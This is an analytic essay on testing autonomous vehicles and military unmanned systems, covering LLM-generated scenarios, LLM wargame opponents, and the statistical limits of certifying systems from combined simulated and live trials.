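Testing an image recognizer requires images as well as positions. In *Multimodal Large Language Model Driven Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), from Tsinghua University and the road safety institute of the Ministry of Public Security, use a model that handles images and text to produce corner cases, which are rare and difficult situations. They write that existing methods often fail to generalize to unseen situations. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) continue this work in *Realistic Corner Case Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Multimodal Large Language Model*.

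Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), from Fei-Yue Wang's circle, propose a larger plan in *Parallel Driving with Big Models and Foundation Intelligence in Cyber–Physical–Social Spaces*. They are concerned about the sim-to-real gap in virtual training and the chance that a car meets a dangerous situation it has never practised. They expect digital twins to narrow the gap and generative tools to help with unfamiliar situations by supplying rare cases and even traffic situations that have never happened. Virtual cars would train and be tested on these cases, and engineers would then install the successful models in real cars. Whenever the real and artificial traffic stopped matching, the mismatch would define a new problem and the cycle would start again.

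That last step is the most promising, because it would give the generator real driving behaviour to work from. If real drivers keep stopping before a junction that simulated drivers go straight through, engineers could ask for fifty variations on that junction. But the paper only describes a concept, and much of it concerns models that run inside the car and vehicles that share what they learn. In 2024, Li and colleagues proposed using video from Sora, OpenAI's generator, to verify and validate intelligent vehicles, but IEEE has since retracted their paper over concerns about its peer review.

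To test whether a car detects a cyclist without lights in fog, engineers might fix the road, the cyclist's path and the camera's position, have a generative model draw the scene around them, and feed the clip to the car's software. If the software reports no cyclist, either it missed one or the model drew a gray smear that nobody would recognize, so a person has to check the clip. At 30 seconds each, checking 10,000 clips would take about 83 hours.

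Small errors between frames matter too. If a standing man's position jumps by 0.2 m between frames, at ten frames a second, tracking software may briefly estimate that he is moving at 2 m/s and brake for no reason. A human viewer might not notice the jump.

### Language models as opponents and staff officers

CICC's wargame design describes the battle to a language model in text and turns the reply into moves, but it does not establish how well such a player performs. *Decision Technology Based on Large Language Model for Wargame* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest measurements of performance. Its language model plans for each team, then breaks the plan into tasks for single vehicles and infantry units. Teams exchange messages, the program keeps a memory of earlier play, and after a lost game the model writes down why it lost. In one replay, the red side's vehicles rushed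 ahead of the infantry into an ambush. After several more games, the red side kept its vehicles behind the infantry and lost fewer of them.

Wang Tong's team played against three other programs, including AlphaWar, on a fixed map. The table gives the percentage of games won.

| Program | As red | As blue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.3 | 90.7 | 81.0 |
| Without memory | 68.0 | 88.0 | 78.0 |
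| Without messages between teams | 64.0 | 84.7 | 74.4 |
| RDAgent, a program for comparison | 56.0 | 70.0 | 63.0 |

Every program did better as blue, by 14 to 21 points, so the scenario probably favors blue, and the team was right to play both sides. The percentages are consistent with 50 games per opponent and side, or 300 games per row. The difference between two rows would then have a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the apparent 3-point gain from memory could be luck. On three other maps the full method won 76 to 80% of its games, which is decent evidence that it doesn't depend on one piece of terrain. The tables include no human players.

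A test opponent has to resemble the enemy as well as be strong. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), mostly from the National University of Defense Technology, had several language models write plans for a battle scenario called "Tiger Claw". The models' plans differed in style, and the researchers warned that the choice of model could affect the outcome. A tester who picks one model to play the enemy is therefore also picking a style of fighting, probably without knowing which. Using several models would help, but they may all have learned tactics from much the same public books and articles.

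Battles are also harder to repeat when a language model is involved. Wang Tong's team set the model's "temperature", which controls how much chance enters its choice of words, to 0.95, a fairly high value that keeps the opponent from becoming predictable. To replay a battle, testers have to save the model's replies as well as the random numbers for hits and misses.

Language models can also direct the friendly side. In *Research on Swarm Operations Decision-Making based on Large Language Models*, Zou, Ding and colleagues at Zhejiang University and the Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute had GPT and DeepSeek models command a simulated swarm. They compared the results with those of optimization and learning algorithms and concluded that their framework is feasible and effective. In *Large Language Models in Wargaming*, Chen and Chu (2024), from an aviation industry research center, also see promise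 in language models but warn that they may lack robustness.

Claims outside the journals need more caution. DefenseMirror's *Chinese Researchers Deploy DeepSeek AI to Simulate Military Scenarios* (2025) reported that a team led by Fu Yanfang at Xi'an Technological University could simulate 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that the same job would take people 48 hours. Reuters, which described the system as assessing scenarios, could not verify the claim. The comparison with people is odd because 10,000 scenarios in 48 hours is one every 17 seconds, faster than any staff writes or judges a battle. The 10,000 may be variations on a few basic scenarios with a number changed each time, which a conventional program could also produce.

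In January 2024, the South China Morning Post reported that a PLA laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, and Baidu's shares fell 11.5% on the next trading day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024) examined the journal paper behind the story and argued that the paper contained no military AI and no experiment on Baidu's model.

The evidence that the PLA wants such tools is firmer. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents over six months for tools built on DeepSeek's models. It also reported that some pilots had begun, but procurement documents don't show whether the tools work.

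### Building and tuning the simulation

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) survey uses of language models in digital twins and parallel systems in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Digital Twin Modeling*. Their framework has the same three stages as Wang's theory: description, prediction and prescription. Language models have four roles in it: data collector, information processor, decision-maker and controller. Some of the work they review uses a language model to write the files that define a data center's twin, or to search for workable settings for an existing simulation. They also suggest using language models to design experiments, because engineers otherwise have to generate and evaluate many scenarios to find the ones they want.

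Yang and colleagues' case study is a simulated software company in which GPT-4 plays the chief executive, manager, programmer, reviewer and tester. The company has to build a six-module program using up to six teams. They asked GPT-4 to design the experiment, and it proposed dividing the modules equally among one, two, three or six teams. The system then ran the projects and recorded development time and the number of finished functions.

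GPT-4 kept only four of the 203 ways to divide six different modules among interchangeable teams. Yang and colleagues praise it for skipping unrealistic scenarios, but a skipped division could be faster. If one module takes six weeks and the others two weeks each, three teams with two modules each need eight weeks to finish. Giving one team only the long module and splitting the rest between the other two cuts this to six. The saving in computer time therefore came from an untested assumption that the skipped scenarios were unrealistic. The case is a simulation demonstration and not a digital twin of any particular company, since the agents received general role descriptions rather than a firm's records.

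Using a language model to fill in missing numbers carries a similar risk. An engineer might ask for the braking deceleration of a loaded truck and get 6 m/s², a sensible textbook value, when the actual truck reaches only 4.5 m/s². From 20 m/s, the simulated truck would stop in 33 m and the real one in 44 m. Reading the code would not reveal the error. Engineers could reduce the risk by having the language model mark every number that has no measured source, then varying those numbers between simulation runs.

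Chinese researchers also want language models to write simulation code, as in *Intelligent system modeling using GenAI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Beihang University. Some of the same researchers note in *Towards Intelligent MBSE* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) that good collections of simulation models to learn from are scarce. *Preliminary exploration of test data analysis technology for intelligent system* (Jin and Bao, 2026) proposes a conceptual architecture in which language models and methods for finding causes would analyze test data from military intelligent systems.

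### Plausible, possible and likely

A language model learns what descriptions usually look like, so its scenarios read well but can be physically implausible. For example, in the scenario "A pedestrian leaves the bus stop 60 m from the crossing and steps in front of the car five seconds later," the pedestrian would have to average 12 m/s, faster than any sprinter has run 100 m.

Scenarios that could really happen can also mislead testers about risk. Suppose low sun on a wet road occurs in one left turn in 10,000, and the car's software fails half the time in these conditions and never otherwise. If a generator aims for difficult cases and includes these conditions in one scenario in ten, the software fails 5% of the generated tests but only 0.005% of left turns on the road. Testers can correct for the difference only if they know how often the conditions occur on the road, which they have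 to get from traffic and weather records. Comparable records may not exist for battles.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) point out in *DriveGen* that traffic generators trained on driving data still rely mainly on a single real dataset, which limits the variety of what they produce. They add a language model, whose training text describes far more situations than any fleet of cars has recorded. This could help find cases that one profession has overlooked and another knows well. For example, CICC's list of extreme conditions for swarms leaves out a radio network that splits into two working halves. Engineers who run large computer networks have written about such splits for decades, so a language model might well suggest one.

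A generative model is much less likely to suggest the fault that the gun brigade found in the desert, where the crew's habit of re-aiming by hand spoiled the shots. Apparently nobody had written down before then that the habit mattered with this gun. Xiao Wang and colleagues are right that a model can generate situations that have never happened, but these will mostly be new combinations of familiar things.

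### Letting a separate check decide

Defenders of generated scenarios can reply that the generator only has to propose cases. If a case is nonsense, a separate model or a live trial will expose it, and some computer time will have been wasted.

*Intelligent simulation and decision support for abnormal carrier-based aircraft takeoff and landing* describes a system that uses language models to simulate emergencies on an aircraft carrier's deck, which are too rare for commanders to learn from experience. The researchers connect one model to a library of material on takeoffs and landings and give it a trigger, such as a burst tire. The model writes several ways the situation could develop. A second model, which stands in for the deck commander, discards the unreasonable ones and chooses among the rest, and the process repeats until the emergency ends. The researchers report that this produced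 complete emergency scenarios from a given trigger. They intend the scenarios as study cases for commanders, not as tests of equipment.

A filter that rejects scenarios a commander finds unlikely may remove the cases testers most need, because a real accident can look unreasonable until it happens. It is safer to reject only scenarios that break a physical limit, such as a pedestrian moving at 12 m/s, and keep those that are merely strange.

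The simulator that runs the remaining scenarios can also be wrong. Suppose a generator proposes 10,000 scenarios and a physics check removes 3,000. The car's software fails 70 of the other 7,000 in simulation, and testers stage the worst of those on a track to see whether the failures are real. But if the simulator doesn't render reflections on wet roads, a scenario with a truck that the software would miss because of those reflections will be among the 6,930 passes. Testers will never stage it on the track, even though the generator proposed it.

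Testers can look for such omissions by also track-testing a random sample of the scenarios that the software passed in simulation. If the software would fail 10% of these scenarios on the track, 20 tests have an 88% chance of including at least one failure ($1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$). If it would fail 1%, the chance is only 18%.

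## Can combined virtual and real testing certify behavior that no one specified?

Twenty track tests can expose a common fault that does not appear in simulation, but finding faults is not enough to certify a system. Staff must also state that its failure rate in service will be below a required limit, and how confident they are. The most ambitious hope for parallel testing is that virtual and real tests together can support such a statement even for behavior that no one specified.

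Its supporters mostly claim less. Li and colleagues offered "more challenging tests to accelerate evaluation and development" of self-driving cars. Liu Dayong and colleagues write that their parallel battlefield meets the "spiral evaluation and upgrade requirements" of unmanned systems. Hu and colleagues go furthest, writing that a test in the virtual ground "can show the performance of autonomous driving". To get from these statements to a certificate, a supporter needs five premises:

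1. Simulation can produce situations that nobody listed.
2. Those situations include the dangerous ones.
3. What happens in simulation also happens in reality.
4. Each exchange with reality makes the simulation's error smaller.
5. The system that staff test is the system that units use.

### Situations nobody listed

Simulated traffic easily produces sequences of events that no one specified. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated highway built at the University of Michigan. Every second, each car changes lanes left or right or picks one of 31 accelerations, with probabilities taken from recorded driving. Ten cars choosing among these 33 actions for ten seconds can produce $33^{100}$ sequences, or about $10^{152}$.

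However, none of those sequences contains an action outside the 33. The accelerations run from −4 to 2 m/s², while a driver braking hard on a dry road slows at about 8 m/s². Suppose the tested car follows another at 30 m/s, 25 m behind, takes 1 s to react and can brake at 8 m/s². If the car ahead brakes at 4 m/s², the gap never falls below 21 m. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the tested car runs out of room 5 m too soon and hits it. The simulation can't produce that crash however long it runs, because none of the 33 actions includes braking harder than 4 m/s².

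Engineers can widen the range, or let a model learn the actions from data. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a learned traffic model that reproduces the rate, type and severity of real crashes. This is progress, because the model can pick up habits that no engineer would have thought to include. But it depends on plentiful recordings of ordinary traffic, and there is nothing comparable for battles. Simulation therefore produces situations that nobody listed, but it builds them from actions and conditions that somebody listed or recorded.

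Tests also need to include dangerous situations, and testers can search for these instead of waiting for them to occur. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents a program that evolves scenarios in which several self-driving vehicles affect one another on copies of real highways and suburban roads. This kind of search suits faults like the split patrol swarm, where every vehicle follows its rules and the danger comes from how the vehicles interact.

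A search that is good at finding hard scenarios neglects most of the possible ones. In their 2023 survey of self-driving research, Chen and colleagues write that finding hard scenarios quickly is difficult to balance with covering as many possible scenarios as they can, and that the problem "remains unsolved". This admission is significant because Li Li and Fei-Yue Wang co-wrote the survey four years after they presented parallel testing in *Science Robotics*.

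Suppose a fault shows up in one random run in 2,000. If testers spread 10,000 runs evenly, they have a 99% chance of seeing it. If the search uses 9,000 of those runs around a different failure it has already found, the other 1,000 have only a 39% chance of revealing the fault.

A supporter can answer that a certificate doesn't require finding every dangerous situation, as long as the missed ones are rare enough. That is a fair answer, and the question then becomes how often the missed situations occur.

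### What a clean record proves

If a system fails in a share $p$ of runs, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.001$ and $n = 3{,}000$, this is just under 5%. So after 3,000 runs without a failure, staff can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For other values of $n$, the 95% upper bound after no failures is approximately $3/n$.

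The bound applies only to the mix of situations that the runs came from. Suppose one mission in 100 takes place in smoke, the simulator has no smoke, and the system always fails in smoke. The real failure rate is then at least 1%, ten times the bound, and three million runs without a failure wouldn't reveal it. Staff can claim only that the failure rate is at most 0.1% plus the share of missions unlike anything in the sample, and they can't estimate that share from the runs.

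Random sampling from real missions covers situations that nobody listed. If staff could watch 3,000 randomly chosen missions, about 30 would involve smoke, whether or not anyone had thought of it. A simulator can't do this because somebody has to build whatever it samples from.

### Passing in simulation and failing in reality

Even for situations that the simulator includes, a clean simulated record says something about reality only if the two agree. A real run that fails either also fails in simulation or passes there. Therefore

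$$P(\text{fails in reality}) \le P(\text{fails in simulation}) + d,$$

where $d$ is the chance that a run passes in simulation and fails in reality.

Staff can measure $d$ only by running the same cases in both simulation and real tests. Suppose they do this 30 times and no case passes in simulation but fails in the real test. The chance of that result is $(1-d)^{30}$, which stays above 5% until $d$ reaches about 9.5%. The table shows the resulting upper limit on the real failure rate when every simulated run passes and no paired real test fails.

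| Simulated runs | 30 pairs | 300 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 9.6% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 3,000,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Each of the two added bounds holds with 95% confidence, so their sum holds with at least 90%. Running a thousand times as many simulations lowers the limit by about 0.1 percentage points, while using ten times as many pairs cuts it by nearly 90%, so the limit depends mainly on the live trials. If all 30 live runs passed, staff could claim a failure rate below 9.5% without using the simulation.

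People who know the equipment may reasonably believe that $d$ is far below 10%. Engineers may have tested its parts separately, and 9.5% is only the worst value that the 30 pairs do not rule out. Staff can include such knowledge by pooling the evidence with Bayesian methods, but then the weight they give the simulation may decide the result.

The real test in each pair also has to use real surroundings as well as a real vehicle. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a test of a real vehicle in simulated surroundings still misses sensor noise and changing light. If staff compare a simulator with a linked proving ground of this type, a recognizer that fails in low sun may pass in both. They would then have to add another term for the difference between the proving ground and the road, and measure it with further trials.

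### Learning from each exchange

But $d$ doesn't stay the same in parallel testing. Hu and colleagues present repeated updating of the virtual and real grounds as the remedy for the gap between them. This works in simple cases such as the truck convoy, where three updates reduced the error in the modeled delay from 0.4 s to 0.05 s.

Staff can't use the same trials both to correct a simulation and to show that it is correct. Suppose 3 of 30 pairs disagree, and engineers adjust the simulation until all 30 agree. The adjustment partly produced that agreement, so it no longer bounds $d$, and staff need new pairs. If they do five rounds of 30 pairs and adjust the simulation after each of the first four, only the last 30 pairs test the final version. If those 30 all agree, the bound is 9.5%, even though staff have run 150 live trials. If they had left the simulation alone and seen no disagreement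 in all 150 pairs, the bound would have been 2%.

Staff can compromise by using 100 of the trials for corrections and saving 50 to check the result. If the check is clean, the bound on $d$ is about 6%. The corrections may well have made the true value much smaller, but 50 clean trials are too few to prove it.

Engineers can also use the exchange to estimate how much remains to be learned. Suppose they sort the mismatches from 100 live runs into kinds, such as late braking or a missed echo, and find seven kinds, four of which occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate then puts the chance that the next run shows a new kind of mismatch at about 4 in 100. If that figure falls from one round to the next, new kinds of mismatch are becoming rarer.

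This estimate is probably the best support data could give to the hope of covering unspecified behavior, because it concerns things nobody had listed. But it requires live runs with the same mix of cases as real service. In parallel testing, choosing the hardest or least certain cases for the track is recommended, which is better for finding mismatches but makes the estimate invalid.

### The version that units use

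A bound applies only to the version tested. Cui and colleagues note that manufacturers keep updating driving software over the air, which steadily increases the demand for testing. The Michigan team acknowledged in 2021 that a changed vehicle may need a "brand-new testing process".

The simulated part of that process takes few resources to repeat, and testers can reuse some earlier results. *Sim2Val* allows them to use records from an older version of the software in place of simulation results, as long as they have some paired results for the new version. The better the old records predict the new version's results, the more they help.

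Staff still need 30 new pairs for each version. With monthly updates, that means 360 live trials a year, and each version gets only the 9.5% bound. Staff could freeze the software for a year and run all 360 trials on one version, which would give a bound of about 0.8% if every trial were clean. But units would then spend a year fighting with the help of software that can't be updated to reflect what they encounter.

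The system being tested also includes its users. The gun that missed in the desert had passed its firing trials, but its crew then added a manual step that spoiled its aim.

### Sampling rare events on purpose

Importance sampling is a good way to reduce the enormous number of runs needed to test for rare failures. Engineers make dangerous events common in the test, then correct for this by weighting each run. The weight is the probability of the run's events in real traffic divided by their probability in the test.

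Suppose another driver cuts in sharply in one run in 1,000, and testers raise this to one run in two. A run with a cut-in gets the weight $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. If the car crashes in 20 of 1,000 test runs, all of them with a cut-in, the estimated crash rate is

$$\frac{20 \times 0.002}{1{,}000} = 0.00004,$$

or one crash in 25,000 ordinary runs. Without the method, testers would need about 500,000 runs to see 20 crashes.

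The runs without a cut-in matter a lot because each has a weight of $0.999/0.5 \approx 2$. If the car had crashed in one of them, the estimate would have jumped to about 0.002, fifty times higher. Even with no crash in those 500 or so runs, the zero-failure bound on the crash rate in ordinary driving is still 0.6%. The estimate of 0.00004 is therefore safe to use only if testers already have good reason to think the car almost never crashes without a cut-in. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to measure known dangers, but it does little to rule out unknown ones.

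A University of Michigan team applied the method to a real car in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). The surrounding cars mostly drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments a neural network makes one of them perform a hostile maneuver, with a known probability. Lead author Shuo Feng has since moved to Tsinghua University.

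The network was hard to train because ordinary traffic is rarely dangerous, so the researchers kept only the moments when a crash was possible. In a related exercise, where the network was trained only to cause crashes, they discarded 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on all the data made no progress.

In the basic simulation, a car drove 400 m along a two-lane highway. It crashed in 0.000016% of runs in natural traffic and in 0.32% of runs in the hostile traffic, about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the test. Testers needed about 91,000 runs on average to reach a set precision, instead of 190 million. The natural rate comes from about 37 crashes in 234 million runs, so it is uncertain by roughly a quarter either way, but the results are still strong evidence that the method works in simulation.

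The team then drove a real Lincoln MKZ with open-source driving software on a 4 km highway track and on an urban track. The other cars existed only in a simulator that reacted to the real car's movements. This setup is the closest foreign counterpart to China's linked proving grounds. Feng and colleagues report that testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster across their simulation and track experiments.

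They also call the results unbiased, meaning that on average the method gives the same crash rate as their model of natural traffic. That model may still differ from real traffic. Importance sampling removes the extra testing that rare events require, but it does not change $d$.

It also needs the frequency of each event in real service. The 2021 highway study took its probabilities from dry roads in daylight, at speeds between 20 and 40 m/s, so its weights would not apply to the truck on the wet road. When its researchers simulated two standard models of driver behavior, using settings others had fitted to traffic in Virginia and Shanghai, the patterns of speed and distance looked unnatural.

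### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Another group of methods accepts that the simulator is wrong and measures by how much. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a technique called prediction-powered inference. If $f_j$ are the scores of $N$ simulated runs, and $Y_i$ and $f_i$ are the real and simulated scores of $n$ paired runs, a simple version of the estimate is

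$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

The first term is precise but biased, and the second removes the bias. *Sim2Val* corrects its simulated drives in much the same way. Badithela and colleagues add a confidence interval that is valid even for small samples, and they warn that *Sim2Val*'s intervals can be too narrow.

The researchers tested the method on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. With 60 paired trials alone, the 90% interval for the robot's average score was 18.7 points wide. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed it to 16 points. They calculate that this saved more than 25% of the real trials, since reaching the same width without the added simulations would have taken about 80. With a second robot-control network, they saved just over 20%. For that network they also increased the simulated runs to 50,000 by reusing objects,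 but the interval stopped shrinking at around 5,000 because the 60 pairs limited how narrow it could get.

The saving in real tests can be far larger, or zero. *Sim2Val* reports a correlation of 0.995 between simulated and real results for a vehicle's distance to the nearest other vehicle at intersections. With that correlation, 138 paired events and 781 simulated ones gave as much precision as 807 real events. For a four-legged robot's ability to hold a commanded speed, the correlation was 0.07, and the 200 pairs gave no more precision than 200 real runs.

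Badithela and colleagues saw a similar failure when they restricted the second network to starting positions where it usually succeeded. The correlation fell to −0.05, and the simulated runs added nothing. This matters for approval because a weapon nearly ready for service also succeeds most of the time. Its few failures may come from small details of a particular trial, which are the hardest for a simulator to predict.

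A newer method in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), also for robots, splits the permitted chance of error between the two terms of the formula. It assigns about nine-tenths to the correction from real trials and the rest to the simulated average, which shows that nearly all the uncertainty is in the correction.

These methods are the best available answer to the objection that simulated results don't hold in reality, because they don't require the simulator to be accurate. They do assume that every run, real or simulated, is a random draw from the situations the system will meet in service. *Sim2Val* lists this assumption as a limitation, since developers tend to collect interesting or dangerous cases. It adds that its method estimates average performance, which may hide rare disasters.

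### When the enemy chooses the situations

Traffic comes close enough to meeting that assumption. The share of drivers who cut in sharply on a given highway is probably much the same this month as last, and researchers can measure it. But that share may shift once the system is in use. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* warns that people may drive differently near a self-driving car, for instance if they learn that it always gives way.

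An enemy deliberately changes the mix of missions. Suppose an unmanned vehicle fails in 40% of missions where the enemy uses decoys and in 1% of the others. In exercises, decoys appear in one mission in 100, so the overall failure rate is about 1.4%. If the enemy notices the weakness and uses decoys in half of all missions, the rate rises to 20.5%. The vehicle hasn't changed, and the simulator may have predicted every mission correctly. The only error was in the assumed frequency of decoys, which no amount of earlier testing could have corrected.

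Staff can avoid weighting the tactics by requiring a low failure rate against each one. If the system fails less than 1% of the time against each of 20 tactics, it also fails less than 1% of the time against any mixture of them. This approach is sound but requires many live trials. Showing a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 trials per tactic without a failure, or nearly 6,000 in all. Being 95% confident about all 20 tactics at once takes about twice as many. A simulator can help by showing which tactics deserve the most trials.

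The guarantee then covers any mixture of the 20 tactics but no tactic outside that list. An opponent looking for a gap in the test program will try to invent a new tactic, so unlisted situations are more likely in war than in traffic.

### Finding, estimating and certifying

Much of the disagreement about combined testing comes from treating different aims as one:

| Aim | What evidence it takes | What simulated runs add |
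|---|---|---|
| Finding failures | One failure that also happens in reality | A great deal, since a false alarm costs only a live trial |
| Estimating a failure rate | Runs from a known mix of situations, some of them paired | Precision, down to a floor set by the pairs |
| Certifying | An upper limit that holds for every permitted use | Little, if failures are rare |

Combined testing is well suited to finding failures, which doesn't require all five premises. The simulator can be wrong about half the cases it flags and still save months of work, provided that staff repeat the flagged cases on a track. Li and colleagues' 2019 claim that challenging tests speed up evaluation and development is plausible for this use.

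Testers can estimate a rate for driving on a type of road that researchers have recorded thoroughly. For a weapon, they can estimate one for exercises, where the organizers control the mix of scenarios.

On present evidence, combined testing can't certify behavior that no one specified. It can support a narrower claim, for example that version 4 of the software fails in under 1% of daytime patrols of a certain kind, with 95% confidence. Staff can make this claim by counting failures, without specifying or even understanding the software's behavior, but they need to specify the situations and complete about 300 live patrols without a failure.

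### Limits, monitoring and retesting

Staff who can't certify a system for every condition can restrict it to the conditions they have tested. Suppose they approve a vehicle for dry ground and clear air, and 5% of its missions run into other conditions. If an onboard monitor detects nine in ten of these cases and hands control back to a person, 0.5% of missions continue outside the approved conditions. Even if the vehicle fails on all of them, they add at most 0.5 percentage points to the failure rate.

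The monitor is the weak part, because it also has to work in conditions that staff didn't test. A sensor can detect smoke fairly easily, but no sensor detects situations unlike the training data reliably enough to solve this problem. An enemy who knows the limits can also use a smoke generator to push the vehicle outside them. The limits then prevent accidents but also take the vehicle out of the fight, as the enemy intended.

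Monitoring in service covers situations that nobody listed, because every mission is a real run under the real mix of conditions. After 300 clean missions, staff can claim a failure rate below 1% for conditions like those so far. Monitoring can also reveal changes in that rate. If it rises from 1% to 5%, there is a 64% chance of at least one failure in the next 20 missions and a 95% chance in the next 60. One or two failures don't prove a change, so staff would also want to record near misses, which are more frequent. These records depend on units using the equipment and reporting honestly, and some PLA units keep new equipment locked away. Another drawback of monitoring is that soldiers encounter the failures that testers missed.

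After an update, staff can repeat every simulated run and a smaller set of live ones, and send the new version to a few units first. If one vehicle in ten gets the update, a serious new fault affects only a tenth of the fleet while evidence accumulates. This works for peacetime patrols, but in a war the update may be a response to a tactic the enemy adopted a week earlier. Commanders would then have to choose between the old version, which has a good record against the previous tactic, and a new one with almost no record.
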